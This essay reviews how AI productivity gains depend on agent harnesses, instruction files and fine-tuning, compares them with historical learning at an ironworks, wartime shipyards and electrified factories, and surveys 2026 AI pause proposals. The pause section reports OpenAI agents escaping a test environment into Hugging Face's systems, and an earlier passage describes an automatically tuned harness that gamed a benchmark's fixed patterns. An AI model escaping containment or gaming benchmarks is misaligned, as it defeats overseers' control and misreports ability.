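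Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress. The two statements are compatible, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the overall speed-up is the researchers' speed-up raised to the power 0.55, with computing power held constant. Under this formula, researchers who are 2.83 times as productive would make progress 1.77 times as fast, and they would need to be 3.5 times as productive to double its pace.

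Kwa's quarterly figures show how hard it is to separate the causes. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, when he thinks staff already had both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, although Anthropic did not release Opus 4.6 until February 2026. The figure rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, when staff had the newer Mythos Preview, and then to 8 times. Over the same months, staff also gained practice and presumably improved their procedures. They were an unusual group because they build the models, know their weaknesses and can ask the people who trained them. OpenAI's Codex team has similar advantages, and it is improving the same tool it uses all day.

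As with METR's returning developers, Anthropic could measure the effect of practice by having staff go back to an older model for some projects, though many would probably refuse to give up the newer one.

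## The same model with better software, instructions and fine-tuning around it

At Anthropic, the models improved while people were getting more practice, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The effects of software and instructions are easier to isolate, because researchers can run one model on the same tasks under two harnesses, or with and without written instructions, and compare the scores.

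### What can change while the weights stay fixed

At each step of a task, an agent's harness sends the model the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier commands. The model replies with a command. The harness runs it, then sends everything back with the result added, and this repeats until the agent finishes or reaches a limit.

Developers can improve this loop without changing the model's weights. They can write project instructions, such as which command runs the tests. They can add checks that show an agent any failing tests before it declares a task finished. They can also have one agent search the code while another edits it, or ask a question several times and take the most common answer. If a model is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five answers is right about 84% of the time, at five times the cost. Models tend to repeat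 their mistakes, so the real gain is smaller.

Retrieval means searching a collection of documents and adding the relevant ones to the text a model is given. It can easily make the model's answers worse. In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave models access to more than 500,000 solved maths problems. Adding randomly chosen examples cut one model's score by 5.8 percentage points, but a retrieval method found by an automated search raised the average score of five models by 4.7 points, from 34.1%.

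Vendors can also run a model more cheaply, with faster chips or by processing many requests together. The answers stay the same, but checking them or asking several times costs less.

### The 2023 review and what came after it

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure such improvements on a common scale. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's training compute (the computation used to train it) to raise its score by the same amount. If a better prompt lifts a model to the level of one trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

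Most of the techniques the researchers reviewed had a gain above 5. Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks, at about ten times the running cost. Fine-tuning a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine had a gain above 20 on some benchmarks and used about 0.1% of the original training compute. But these gains applied to particular kinds of task, whereas more training compute helps with almost everything. The researchers based their estimates on other papers' results and had little confidence in any single one.

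Vendors have since trained some of these techniques into the models themselves. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, reached the public in late 2024, and asking one to think step by step probably adds little. Vendors also now train models to use the tools in their own harnesses. Much of the search for improvements has moved to agent harnesses.

### One model under several harnesses

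Public leaderboards suggest that the harness matters a great deal. Lee and colleagues collected results for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The model solved 58.0% of the tasks in Claude Code and 81.8% in the best-scoring harness, although they could not reproduce the top score from the published code. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on SWE-bench Pro, which asks agents to fix real software issues. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks under a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, while six leading models differed by only 4.9 points under the standard harness. Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness often matters more than the model.

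That holds for models of similar strength at a given time, but over time new models have added more. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), scores under one simple harness rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Opus 4.5, which came out about nine months later.

Leaderboard entries come from different teams, many of which tuned their harness to the benchmark. Controlled experiments with general-purpose harnesses find much smaller differences. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models under three harnesses on a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models under three harnesses on command-line tasks.

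| Source | Model | Tasks | Worst harness | Best harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (leaderboard) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 58.0% | 81.8% |
| Lee and colleagues (leaderboard) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89 | 13.9% | 37.6% |
| Dan and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | 642 | 95.6% | 96.6% |
| Dan and colleagues | Kimi K3 | 642 | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Dan and colleagues | Inkling | 642 | 84.1% | 91.6% |
| Vats and Golev | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 50 | 48% | 50% |
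| Vats and Golev | MiniMax M2.5 | 50 | 38% | 46% |

The differences for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are small partly because a model that already solves 96% of the tasks can gain at most four points. Inkling, the weakest of the three, was the most sensitive to the harness. With only 50 tasks, Vats and Golev could not distinguish most of the differences they measured from chance.

A harness can make a large difference when it removes a specific obstacle. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two harnesses for a model limited to a context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) of about 20,000 tokens. The basic harness kept the whole conversation and stopped when the window was full. The improved one shortened old command results and stepped in when the model repeated itself. The model solved 43 of 169 tasks with the basic harness and 72 with the improved one. With a window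 of about 262,000 tokens, the difference almost disappeared.

### Automated tuning and overfitting

Developers increasingly let an AI agent improve the harness. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-5.4 fixed and started from a harness with a single tool for running commands. In each round, one agent attempted the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, another analysed its failures and a third edited the harness. The third agent predicted which tasks each edit would fix, and the system withdrew edits that didn't work. Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the score from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for OpenAI's own Codex harness.

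But the search and the final test used the same tasks. When Lin and colleagues tried the finished harness on SWE-bench Verified, a different set of 500 software issues, it solved 75.6%, against 75.2% for the starting harness, and used 12% fewer tokens.

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the gains from tuning a harness would disappear outside the benchmark, splitting each gain into three parts. For example, a tuned harness might raise a score from 40 to 60. If the original harness scores 45 with the same amount of computation, 5 of the 20 points come from extra computation. If the tuned harness drops to 50 once the researchers remove shortcuts that work only on that benchmark, 10 points come from overfitting. At most, the remaining 5 points are a general improvement.

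In 21 cases with a significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%. In one extreme case, the search for a better harness for a very small model produced a 503-line program that followed the benchmark's fixed patterns. This raised the score on simulated household tasks from 0% to 100% without calling the model. Tuning Claude Opus 4.8's harness raised its score on a maths benchmark by 48.6 points, entirely through overfitting, and brought no significant gain on SWE-bench Verified.

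Smaller models made gains on SWE-bench Verified that looked more general, but two of the four that went through the *Meta-Harness* search did worse on new tasks than with the original harness. Even the part of a gain that looks general can therefore be illusory.

*Self-Harness* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Scores improved in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, both on the tasks used to propose edits and on a separate set. The largest gain was from 44.4% to 85.0%. However, the method rejected edits that lowered the score on the separate set, so those tasks were not a fully independent test.

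### Instructions that raised costs

Adding written project instructions is the easiest change a team can make, and agent vendors recommend it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions on 438 Python tasks with four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. Of these tasks, 300 came from popular projects without instruction files and 138 from lesser-known projects whose developers had written them.

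Files written by the models themselves lowered success rates by 0.5 points on the popular projects and 2 points on the others, drops that could easily be chance. They also raised costs by 20% and 23%, which could not be chance. Files written by developers raised success rates by 2.4 points, which could also be chance, and increased costs.

The agents did follow the instructions. When a file mentioned a particular tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. Most of the model-written files contained an overview of the code, but these overviews didn't help agents find the relevant files any sooner.

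A smaller study of three Python projects, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), also found no measurable gain in correctness, though it could have missed a gain of up to 10 or 15 points. Neither result contradicts *A Few Pages of Markdown*, which linked instruction files to a smaller loss of code quality. A test that checks whether a bug is fixed doesn't measure whether the code follows a team's conventions. Python is also very common in training data, so instructions may help more with rarer languages.

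### Running cost

The cost of a finished task is the number of tokens per attempt, multiplied by the price per token and divided by the share of attempts that succeed. If an attempt uses a million tokens at $2 per million and half of attempts succeed, each finished task costs $4. Raising the success rate from 50% to 55% cuts this to $3.64. Halving token use instead cuts it to $2. If the vendor also halves its price, the cost falls to $1.

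Harnesses can affect token use far more than success. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in the most efficient of Dan and colleagues' three harnesses and 2.6 million in the least efficient, with nearly the same success rate. GLM-5.3's token use was about the same in all three.

Vats and Golev report a much larger gap in token use, about fortyfold, between the harnesses Goose and OpenCode. That figure is probably too high. Goose's reported total with Qwen 3.6 Plus works out at about 750 tokens per step, but an agent normally resends the whole conversation at each step, which would take far more. Goose's count therefore probably leaves out much of the text.

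Price per token can also fall after a model's release. Operators can use better chips, and they can save memory by storing the weights with less precision, as Lewis did. This technically changes the weights, but without further training.

### Do the gains shrink, and do they last?

Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, followed harness improvements round by round on a travel-planning benchmark. The score is the share of tasks for which the agent delivers a plan, multiplied by the average quality of those plans. At the start, the small model Qwen3.5-4B delivered a plan for 59% of tasks, with an average quality of 0.27, for a score of 0.16. If a harness made it deliver plans more often without improving their average quality, the score could never exceed 0.27.

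Thirteen rounds of tuning the harness raised the delivery rate to 88% and the score to 0.29. Average quality also rose, but mainly because the agent now delivered plans for a different mix of tasks. The tuning had mostly fixed loops and wasted steps. The share of attempts that ended in a poor plan rose from 10% to 28%, because many attempts that used to get stuck now produced a poor plan. Tuning the harness brought no gain in three of the nine cases Tian and colleagues report, and in all three the model's plans were very poor to begin with.

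On a web-browsing benchmark, the score rose by 0.14 over thirteen rounds, and 0.12 of that came from a single change in round ten, which let the model see the last two web pages instead of one. A few rounds with little improvement are therefore weak evidence that further search won't help. The gains from separate changes also don't simply add up. Lin and colleagues found that their improved memory alone beat Codex on the hardest tasks, while the complete harness, with all the improvements, did slightly worse than Codex.

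Stronger models seem to gain less. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites several studies in which weaker or mid-range models gained more than the strongest ones.

Some gains from a harness carry over to other models. Lin and colleagues' harness raised the Terminal-Bench scores of three other model families by 5 to 10 points without further tuning. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026), a harness tuned on a weaker model raised that model's success rate from 29.2% to 78.0% and a stronger model's from 84.4% to 93.6%. Much of what the weaker model needed was evidently unnecessary for the stronger one.

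How long each part of the setup around a model stays useful probably depends on its purpose. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) argues that parts that make up for a model's weaknesses, such as detailed step-by-step instructions, tend to become unnecessary as models improve. Parts that organise the work, such as separate roles for different agents, may last. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), automatic checks and stored memory carry over between models far better than prompts worded for a particular model.

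These tests mostly moved harnesses between models of the same period. *DarwinX* (2026), another study of automated tuning, leaves open how much of a harness still works with the next generation of models. If little does, firms will have to redo the work with every release instead of building on it for years.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can fix problems that a harness can't. Tian and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons to a model's weights, on fewer than 100 successful attempts per model. The table shows scores on 72 tasks that neither the harness search nor the training used.

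| Model | Original harness | Improved harness | Original harness, fine-tuned | Improved harness, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

For the smaller model, combining the two methods worked better than using either alone. For the larger one, either method was enough on its own, but only fine-tuning greatly reduced poor plans, from 28% of attempts to 5%. An adapter trained on the same examples with the answers shuffled made the 9B model much worse, so the gain depended on the examples having the right answers. On the web-browsing benchmark, fine-tuning didn't reproduce the benefit of seeing a second page, because the model still didn't receive the information on that page.

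Developers of open models have made similar gains after the main training run. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, in the newsletter Interconnects, describes how the OLMoE team raised their model's average evaluation score from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the original training unchanged. Unlike a harness, an adapter works only with the model it was trained for, so a firm that switches models has to train a new adapter, though it can reuse its training examples.

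### How much ability is still unexplored?

Some people argue that nobody knows the upper limit of what any current model can do. Finding it would take years of work on prompts, harnesses, fine-tuning and methods that nobody has invented yet. Developers replace their best models within about a year, because work on the next model usually brings larger gains. The main tasks have also changed, from chat in 2023 and 2024 to coding agents in 2025 and 2026. On this view, the last models that researchers explored thoroughly were ResNet-50, an image model from 2015, and BERT, a language model from 2018, both of which thousands of people worked on for years. The argument matters for proposals to pause AI development. Holden Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that it was hard to rule out that improvements after training could make the models of the time catastrophically dangerous.

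One reply is that heavy commercial use is already a long search for better ways to get results from these models. Many thousands of firms try each leading model on their own work, with money at stake, and rival teams compete to build the best harness. If a simple change could double what a model achieves, someone would probably find it within months and others would copy it.

GPT-3, the model behind the customer-support assistant, is a counterexample. Customers had used it for about a year and a half when OpenAI published InstructGPT, a version fine-tuned on human examples and preferences using about 0.3% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the fine-tuning improved instruction-following as much as increasing the training compute more than 3,900 times would have, but gave no gain on many other language benchmarks. Customers had been trying different prompts,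 but the gain came from a kind of training they could not do.

Vendors now do this kind of training before release, so the easiest gains are probably gone by the time customers get a model. Opus 4.8 showed no significant gain on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests the same is true for harnesses. Much less is known about what years of further training could add to a current frontier model, because vendors keep most of the weights private and soon move on to the next model.

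If one search for better software, instructions and fine-tuning fails to improve a model's performance, a better search might still succeed, but many independent failures would be good evidence of a limit. Researchers could test this with a strong model whose weights anyone can download. Several teams would try to improve its performance for two years, using new tasks each quarter to prevent overfitting, and record whether the best score was still rising.

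## Learning with unchanged equipment: an ironworks, wartime ships and electrified factories

No frontier model has stayed in heavy use for many years, so nobody knows how long people would keep finding better ways to use one. Some factories have run for that long with nearly the same equipment, and the classic examples are an ironworks in Sweden and America's wartime shipyards. The electrification of American factories shows how long organisations can take to reorganise around a new technology.

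### Fifteen years at Horndal

From the mid-1930s, the Horndal ironworks in central Sweden went 15 years with no new investment beyond minor repairs and the replacement of broken equipment. Output per worker-hour still rose by about 2% a year, or about 35% in total. Erik Lundberg, the economist who first described the case, called it "pure productivity", according to *Capitalisn't*, a podcast from the University of Chicago's business school.

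The American economist Kenneth Arrow made Horndal famous in 1962, when he used Lundberg's figures as evidence of learning by doing, the idea that people become more productive by producing things. But Arrow also argued that repeating the same task brings sharply diminishing returns, and that steady improvement needs a supply of new problems. In his model, those problems come from new machines, and people learn as firms install them. A machine already in place never becomes more productive, so a plant like Horndal would not have improved at all.

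The figures for Horndal don't show why output rose. Some replacement parts may have been better than the originals, people may have worked harder, or managers may have found that they could run the plant with fewer workers.

Hendel and Spiegel (2013), in *Tweaking and the Horndal effect*, followed for almost 12 years a small steel mill that had much better records than Horndal. The product stayed the same and the equipment changed little, but output doubled, growing about 6% a year. This is total output, so the rate isn't directly comparable with Horndal's output per worker-hour. The gains came from fewer and shorter shutdowns, more batches of steel per working day and more steel per batch. Because these gains multiply, a mill would double its output by running 26% more days, melting 26% more batches a day and getting 26% more steel from each batch.

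Several capital investments explain about 15% of the increase, and an incentive plan for workers explains about 18%. Hendel and Spiegel attribute most of the remaining two thirds to "tweaking" (many small experiments with how to run the mill). They inferred this by elimination, so the two thirds could also include the effects of other, unrecorded changes.

Tweaking takes effort, unlike passive learning, which is improvement from repetition alone. Thompson (2010) reviewed the research in *Learning by Doing* and concluded that long-lasting productivity growth generally involves something other than passive learning. He also doubted that passive learning can continue without limit. On a single production line, the gains tend to shrink and eventually stop.

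Steel mills probably kept improving for so long because there was so much to adjust. A mill can stop for many reasons, some rare, and a small change to one step can help on its own. By Novikov's reasoning, work with many rare situations takes much longer to master than work with a few common ones. Steelworkers can also weigh what they produce, so they soon find out whether a change helped. Office workers often get slower and vaguer feedback, which would make such adjustments harder.

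### Liberty ships and the effect of extra equipment

During the Second World War, American shipyards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of one standard design. As the yards gained experience, the labour needed for each ship fell by roughly half. Several yards were building the ships at the same time but had finished different numbers, so economists could compare more and less experienced yards on the same date.

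The war also made it easier to tell whether experience lowers costs. In ordinary markets, a firm that cuts its costs can lower its prices and sell more, so low costs may cause high output rather than result from it. In wartime, military needs largely determined how much producers made. Across American war production, about half of the fall in costs can be attributed to accumulated experience. The other half followed a trend over time that did not depend on how much each producer had made.

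In the Liberty ship yards too, practice explains only part of the fall in labour hours. Thompson's earlier research found that the yards kept adding equipment during the programme and that some of the speed came at the expense of quality.

Forecasts are too optimistic when they credit practice with gains that came from new equipment. Suppose a yard halves its labour hours per ship while its total output doubles four times, a saving of about 16% per doubling. If half of that improvement (in proportional terms) came from new equipment, practice alone saved only about 8% per doubling. Over the next four doublings without new equipment, labour hours per ship would fall to 35% of their original level. A planner who credited the whole improvement to practice would expect 25%, so the yard would need about 40% more labour than planned.

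The ships can't show how long the yards would have kept improving, because the programme ended with the war. Improvement might have stopped a year later or continued for a decade.

### Do organisations forget?

Economists often represent forgetting by letting a yard's experience decay from month to month:

K(t) = λ × K(t − 1) + q(t − 1),

where K is the stock of experience, measured in ships, q is the number of ships finished in a month, and λ is the share of experience that the yard keeps from one month to the next. If λ is 1, the yard forgets nothing. If λ is 0.95 and building stops, the yard still has 54% of its experience a year later. If λ is 0.8, it has 7%.

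Forgetting also limits learning in a yard that never stops building. At ten ships a month and a λ of 0.95, experience levels off at 10 / (1 − 0.95) = 200 ships, because the yard then loses as much experience each month as it gains. At a λ of 0.8, the limit is 50 ships.

Earlier research on the wartime yards had found rapid forgetting. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used original records from the National Archives and found much lower rates, which "may well be zero". His data let him allow for changes in what the yards were building. Ignoring those changes could make forgetting look faster than it is, because a yard slows down when it switches to an unfamiliar ship, even if nothing has been forgotten. He also examined how forgetting related to staff turnover.

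This is fairly good evidence that busy organisations don't quickly lose what they have learned. It is weaker evidence about a plant that closes for a year, or a team whose experienced members all leave at once. Much of the knowledge in written procedures or the layout of the workplace may survive when people leave, but anything only they knew is lost.

### How factories used electric motors

A factory probably first used electricity to drive its machines in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power, but productivity in American manufacturing did not surge until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David (1990) compared this delay with the slow effect of computers. Measured by horsepower rather than by number of factories, electric motors provided less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

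*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how electrification changed factories. Before it, a steam engine or water wheel turned long shafts hung from the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts.

At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. From the 1890s, some factories divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. This method, called group drive, saved energy because workers could stop one group without stopping the others. In the third arrangement, unit drive, each machine had its own motor and the factory needed no shafts.

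| Year | Electric share of power driving machinery | Output per worker-hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | Just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Electricity's share of factory power grew about as fast between 1909 and 1919 as in the following decade. But output per worker-hour rose by only 12% in the earlier decade, compared with 72% in the later one, when unit drive became common. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for decades, began to rise.

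Electricity's direct savings were too small to explain such gains. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel for power made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs. Even the largest saving would have lowered total costs by only about 0.75%.

The larger gains came from reorganising the work. With unit drive, managers could arrange machines in the order materials moved through the factory. Overhead cranes could reach areas that shafts and belts had blocked, and one faulty motor stopped only one machine. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers, who often found that output rose by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These were early adopters who chose to report their results, so the average factory probably gained less.

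### Why rebuilding took so long

Electrification was partly a matter of organisational learning, because engineers and managers had to discover what motors were good for. Most manufacturers of the 1880s saw electricity as a way to bring power to a factory. Engineers debated group and unit drive at technical meetings between 1895 and 1904, and in 1926 a General Electric engineer still thought it was often hard to tell which was better. Converting to unit drive did not automatically raise productivity. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers, with free engineering help to use them properly.

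Factories also had a good economic reason to hesitate over unit drive, which in practice often needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive. With group drive, one motor had to meet only the average demand of its machines, since they rarely all needed full power at once. Ten machines that each need 5 horsepower at peak but only 1 on average might share a 10-horsepower motor, while unit drive would require 50 horsepower in total.

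But much of the delay had little to do with learning. According to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999), adoption was slow before the 1920s largely because it wasn't profitable to replace old factories that still worked. If factories last 40 years and owners rebuild them only when they wear out, only a quarter change in a decade, however well owners understand the new method. The price of electricity also fell substantially from about 1914 to 1917, and favourable conditions for investment in the 1920s encouraged firms to build new plants.

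Firms that adopt AI can rewrite instructions or change their review procedures much faster than a manufacturer could replace a building, so they may take less time to adjust. But some of what they have to change is also durable, such as old software that many other systems depend on.

The motors also improved. Before 1885 most produced less than one horsepower. In 1892 Westinghouse began selling alternating-current motors, which were smaller, simpler and cheaper than direct-current motors and did not spark. However, users could not vary their speed without impairing performance. Toolmakers slowly adapted their machines. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers offered 30% of their models in a form suited to unit drive, and a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend. Steam turbines made power from utilities cheaper, and the share of factories' motor capacity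 that ran on purchased electricity rose from 36% in 1909 to 57% in 1919.

Better motors and cheaper power made unit drive more attractive, so electrification doesn't show what learning alone can achieve. But a few manufacturers were already using unit drive before 1900, about 20 years before it became common, so the motors of the time were good enough at least for them.

Output relative to labour and capital combined had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but in the 1920s it grew by more than 5% a year. The surge was unusually broad, with growth accelerating in 13 of the 14 main industry groups that David and Wright examined, which suggests a common cause. Output per unit of capital also rose more in industries that electrified more.

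David and Wright attribute the surge to changes in the labour market as well as to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Firms hired more carefully, and workers changed jobs less often. These changes and electrification may have reinforced each other, because breakdowns were especially disruptive in electrified plants, which made reliable, long-serving workers more valuable. Manufacturers evidently thought that losing experienced workers was costly, even though the shipyard records show little forgetting.

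### Investment that statisticians don't count

Reorganising a firm costs money before it brings any benefit, and much of what the money buys never appears in official statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, model how this affects measured productivity when firms adopt general purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, which many industries use. To use these technologies well, firms have to develop new processes, products and skills. Statisticians count the hours people spend on this work but often miss the procedures and knowledge it produces. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later, when the uncounted investment begins to raise output.

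For example, a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a week. Ten of them spend a year redesigning how the firm works, so measured output per person falls to 0.9 units. The next year everyone returns to production, and the new procedures raise output to 1.2 units each. Measured productivity has risen by a third in a year, but the firm is only 20% more productive than at the start, and part of that gain is a return on the ten employees' year of work.

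Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted American data for uncounted investment related to computer hardware and software, and found that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. In the first version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) put the gap at 11.3% for the end of 2004. Official statistics therefore understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. Most of the effect came from software, and it was still continuing decades after firms began using computers. But computers and software kept improving, which gave firms reasons to keep reorganising, so this is weak evidence that learning would last as long with a fixed technology.

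The effects of AI were small but growing in 2018, well before chatbots built on large language models became popular. A J-curve could now be hiding part of AI's benefit. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, finished work hardly rose after agents arrived. This could mean that employees were spending time on changes that would bring benefits later, or equally that the agents brought little benefit. Only later results could distinguish the two explanations, because a firm that has invested well should then begin to finish more work with the same staff.

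## What a pause in model progress would do to the gains from use

Firms still reorganising around AI would have more time to do so if the models stopped improving. A pause became a political demand in 2026. In June, Anthropic called for a system in which governments and developers could jointly decide to slow or temporarily pause dangerous work (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*, 2026). In July, marchers in San Francisco asked the head of every major AI company to commit to a pause if all the others credibly did the same (Sloan, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, 2026).

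In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down after OpenAI agents escaped a closed test environment and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving*. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him, but President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. It is unclear from these calls exactly what would stop, and the gains that people could still make depend on that.

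### What each proposal would stop

The most detailed plan is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its scenario, Plan A, sets out year by year what the group thinks the United States and China should do. In the scenario, cooperation between the two countries delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) from 2030 to 2040. The group puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%.

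Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the Plan A scenario, explains it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would trace nearly all AI chips and move them to data centres that each side could inspect. Companies could still train models and sell them to businesses, but only below a capability ceiling that both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s the countries would halt progress at about the level of the best human experts and spend years on safety research. Users would therefore keep getting better models for most of a decade before that halt.

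The scenario also contains a stricter alternative, Plan S. In the version Kokotajlo describes in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, nobody may create new AIs, but existing ones keep running and companies can build data centres to serve them. According to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, also wants to negotiate a full stop with China that would last until both countries can ensure that AI cannot escape human control.

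More than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" in October. Members of the group explain in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that are good only for inference, or running a finished model. Two of the researchers told Nautilus, in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, that the pause might last about ten years.

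A narrower proposal would limit only work that helps AI improve AI. Developers would stop training models to do AI research, design chips or pursue long-term strategies, but could still train specialist models for fields such as biology and mathematics. Supporters argue that progress in those fields might even speed up, because companies now use so much of their computing power and staff time to automate AI research. They guess that a frontier-sized training budget spent entirely on biology could make a model 10 to 100 times more capable in that field, but no experiment supports this figure. The limit would also be hard to enforce, because inspectors would have to check what goes into each training run as well as its size.

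| Proposal | What would stop | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop (Plan S) | Creating new models | Running existing models and building data centres for them |
| Hardwired pause | Making chips that can train frontier models | Running approved models on inference-only chips |
| Plan A | Going above a shared, rising ceiling, then a halt at top-expert level | Training and selling models below the ceiling |
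| Limit on AI research | Training models for AI research and related skills | Using existing models and training specialist ones |

Firms could keep improving their harnesses and procedures under all four kinds of pause. It is less certain that they could keep fine-tuning models. A hardwired pause would allow chips with one model's weights built in, and a firm could not adjust those weights. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, imagines a looser rule under which a team could use perhaps a hundredth of a model's original training compute each year to update it.

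The limit on AI research would affect some users much more than others. The skills that make a model good at AI research, such as writing code and running long tasks, are much the same as those that make a coding agent useful. Programmers might therefore see little improvement in their tools while biologists, and perhaps lawyers, get better ones.

### Claims that today's models are enough

Kokotajlo guesses that if AI progress stopped completely, existing models would still change the world over the next 20 years about as much as the internet did. He reasons that people have hardly begun to explore what these models can do, what software they could build around them, or what kinds of business could grow up on top. The evidence on harnesses, the software around a model, partly supports this. Better harnesses have sometimes greatly raised an unchanged model's scores, though the strongest models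 have gained less. An effect on the scale of the internet would probably have to come from new kinds of business, which are much harder to predict.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, gives a shorter period. At the end of 2025 he told Knowledge at Wharton that AI development could stop that day and there would still be ten years of disruption. In a March 2026 post quoted in gentic.news' *The AI Plateau* (2026), he wrote that existing models would transform much white-collar work "over the next 5-10 years". His estimate hardly changed even though models improved considerably between the two statements, which makes sense if the pace of change depends mainly on organisations.

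Mollick's reasons are also about organisations. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Nobody knows anything' and 'this time is different'*, reports Mollick's view that IT departments hold AI back because their job is to reduce risk, and that performance targets push firms towards small improvements to what they already do. Mollick also finds it odd that AI companies are setting up consulting arms, because he would expect models as capable as the companies believe theirs are to be able to help customers put them to use.

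A pause would not by itself remove these obstacles, since a cautious IT department could stay cautious for ten years. "Disruption" also does not necessarily mean higher output, because firms can change people's jobs a great deal without producing much more.

According to a columnist at Semafor, current AI capabilities could bring years of economic growth, but only with more data centres. The choice of proposal therefore matters, because Plan S would let companies keep building data centres, whereas a hardwired pause would gradually retire today's chips and depend on factories producing enough of the new kind.

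### An illustrative sum

None of these claims comes with a calculation. A rough sum can show which parts of the gain need better models:

gain = share of workers using AI × share of their hours spent on AI-assisted work × time saved on that work × pass-through.

Pass-through is the share of saved time that turns into extra finished output. The values below are illustrative, though the starting ones resemble American survey data. If 41% of workers use AI for 15% of their hours, AI-assisted work makes up 6.2% of all hours, close to the measured share. Workers estimate that AI saves them about 26% of the time the work would otherwise have taken. The starting value for pass-through, 0.5, is a guess.

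With 0.41, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.5, the gain is 0.8% of output. With 0.8, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7, it is 5.0%.

| Factor | Starting value | Later value | Gain if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers using AI | 0.41 | 0.80 | 1.5% |
| Share of their hours | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.5% |
| Time saved | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.9% |
| Pass-through | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1% |

The share of workers using AI could probably rise a lot without better models. In the Danish survey, chatbot use was more than twice as common where employers supported it as where they did nothing. But the survey covered only occupations that suit chatbots, so 80% of all workers would be high for an economy that also includes builders and nurses.

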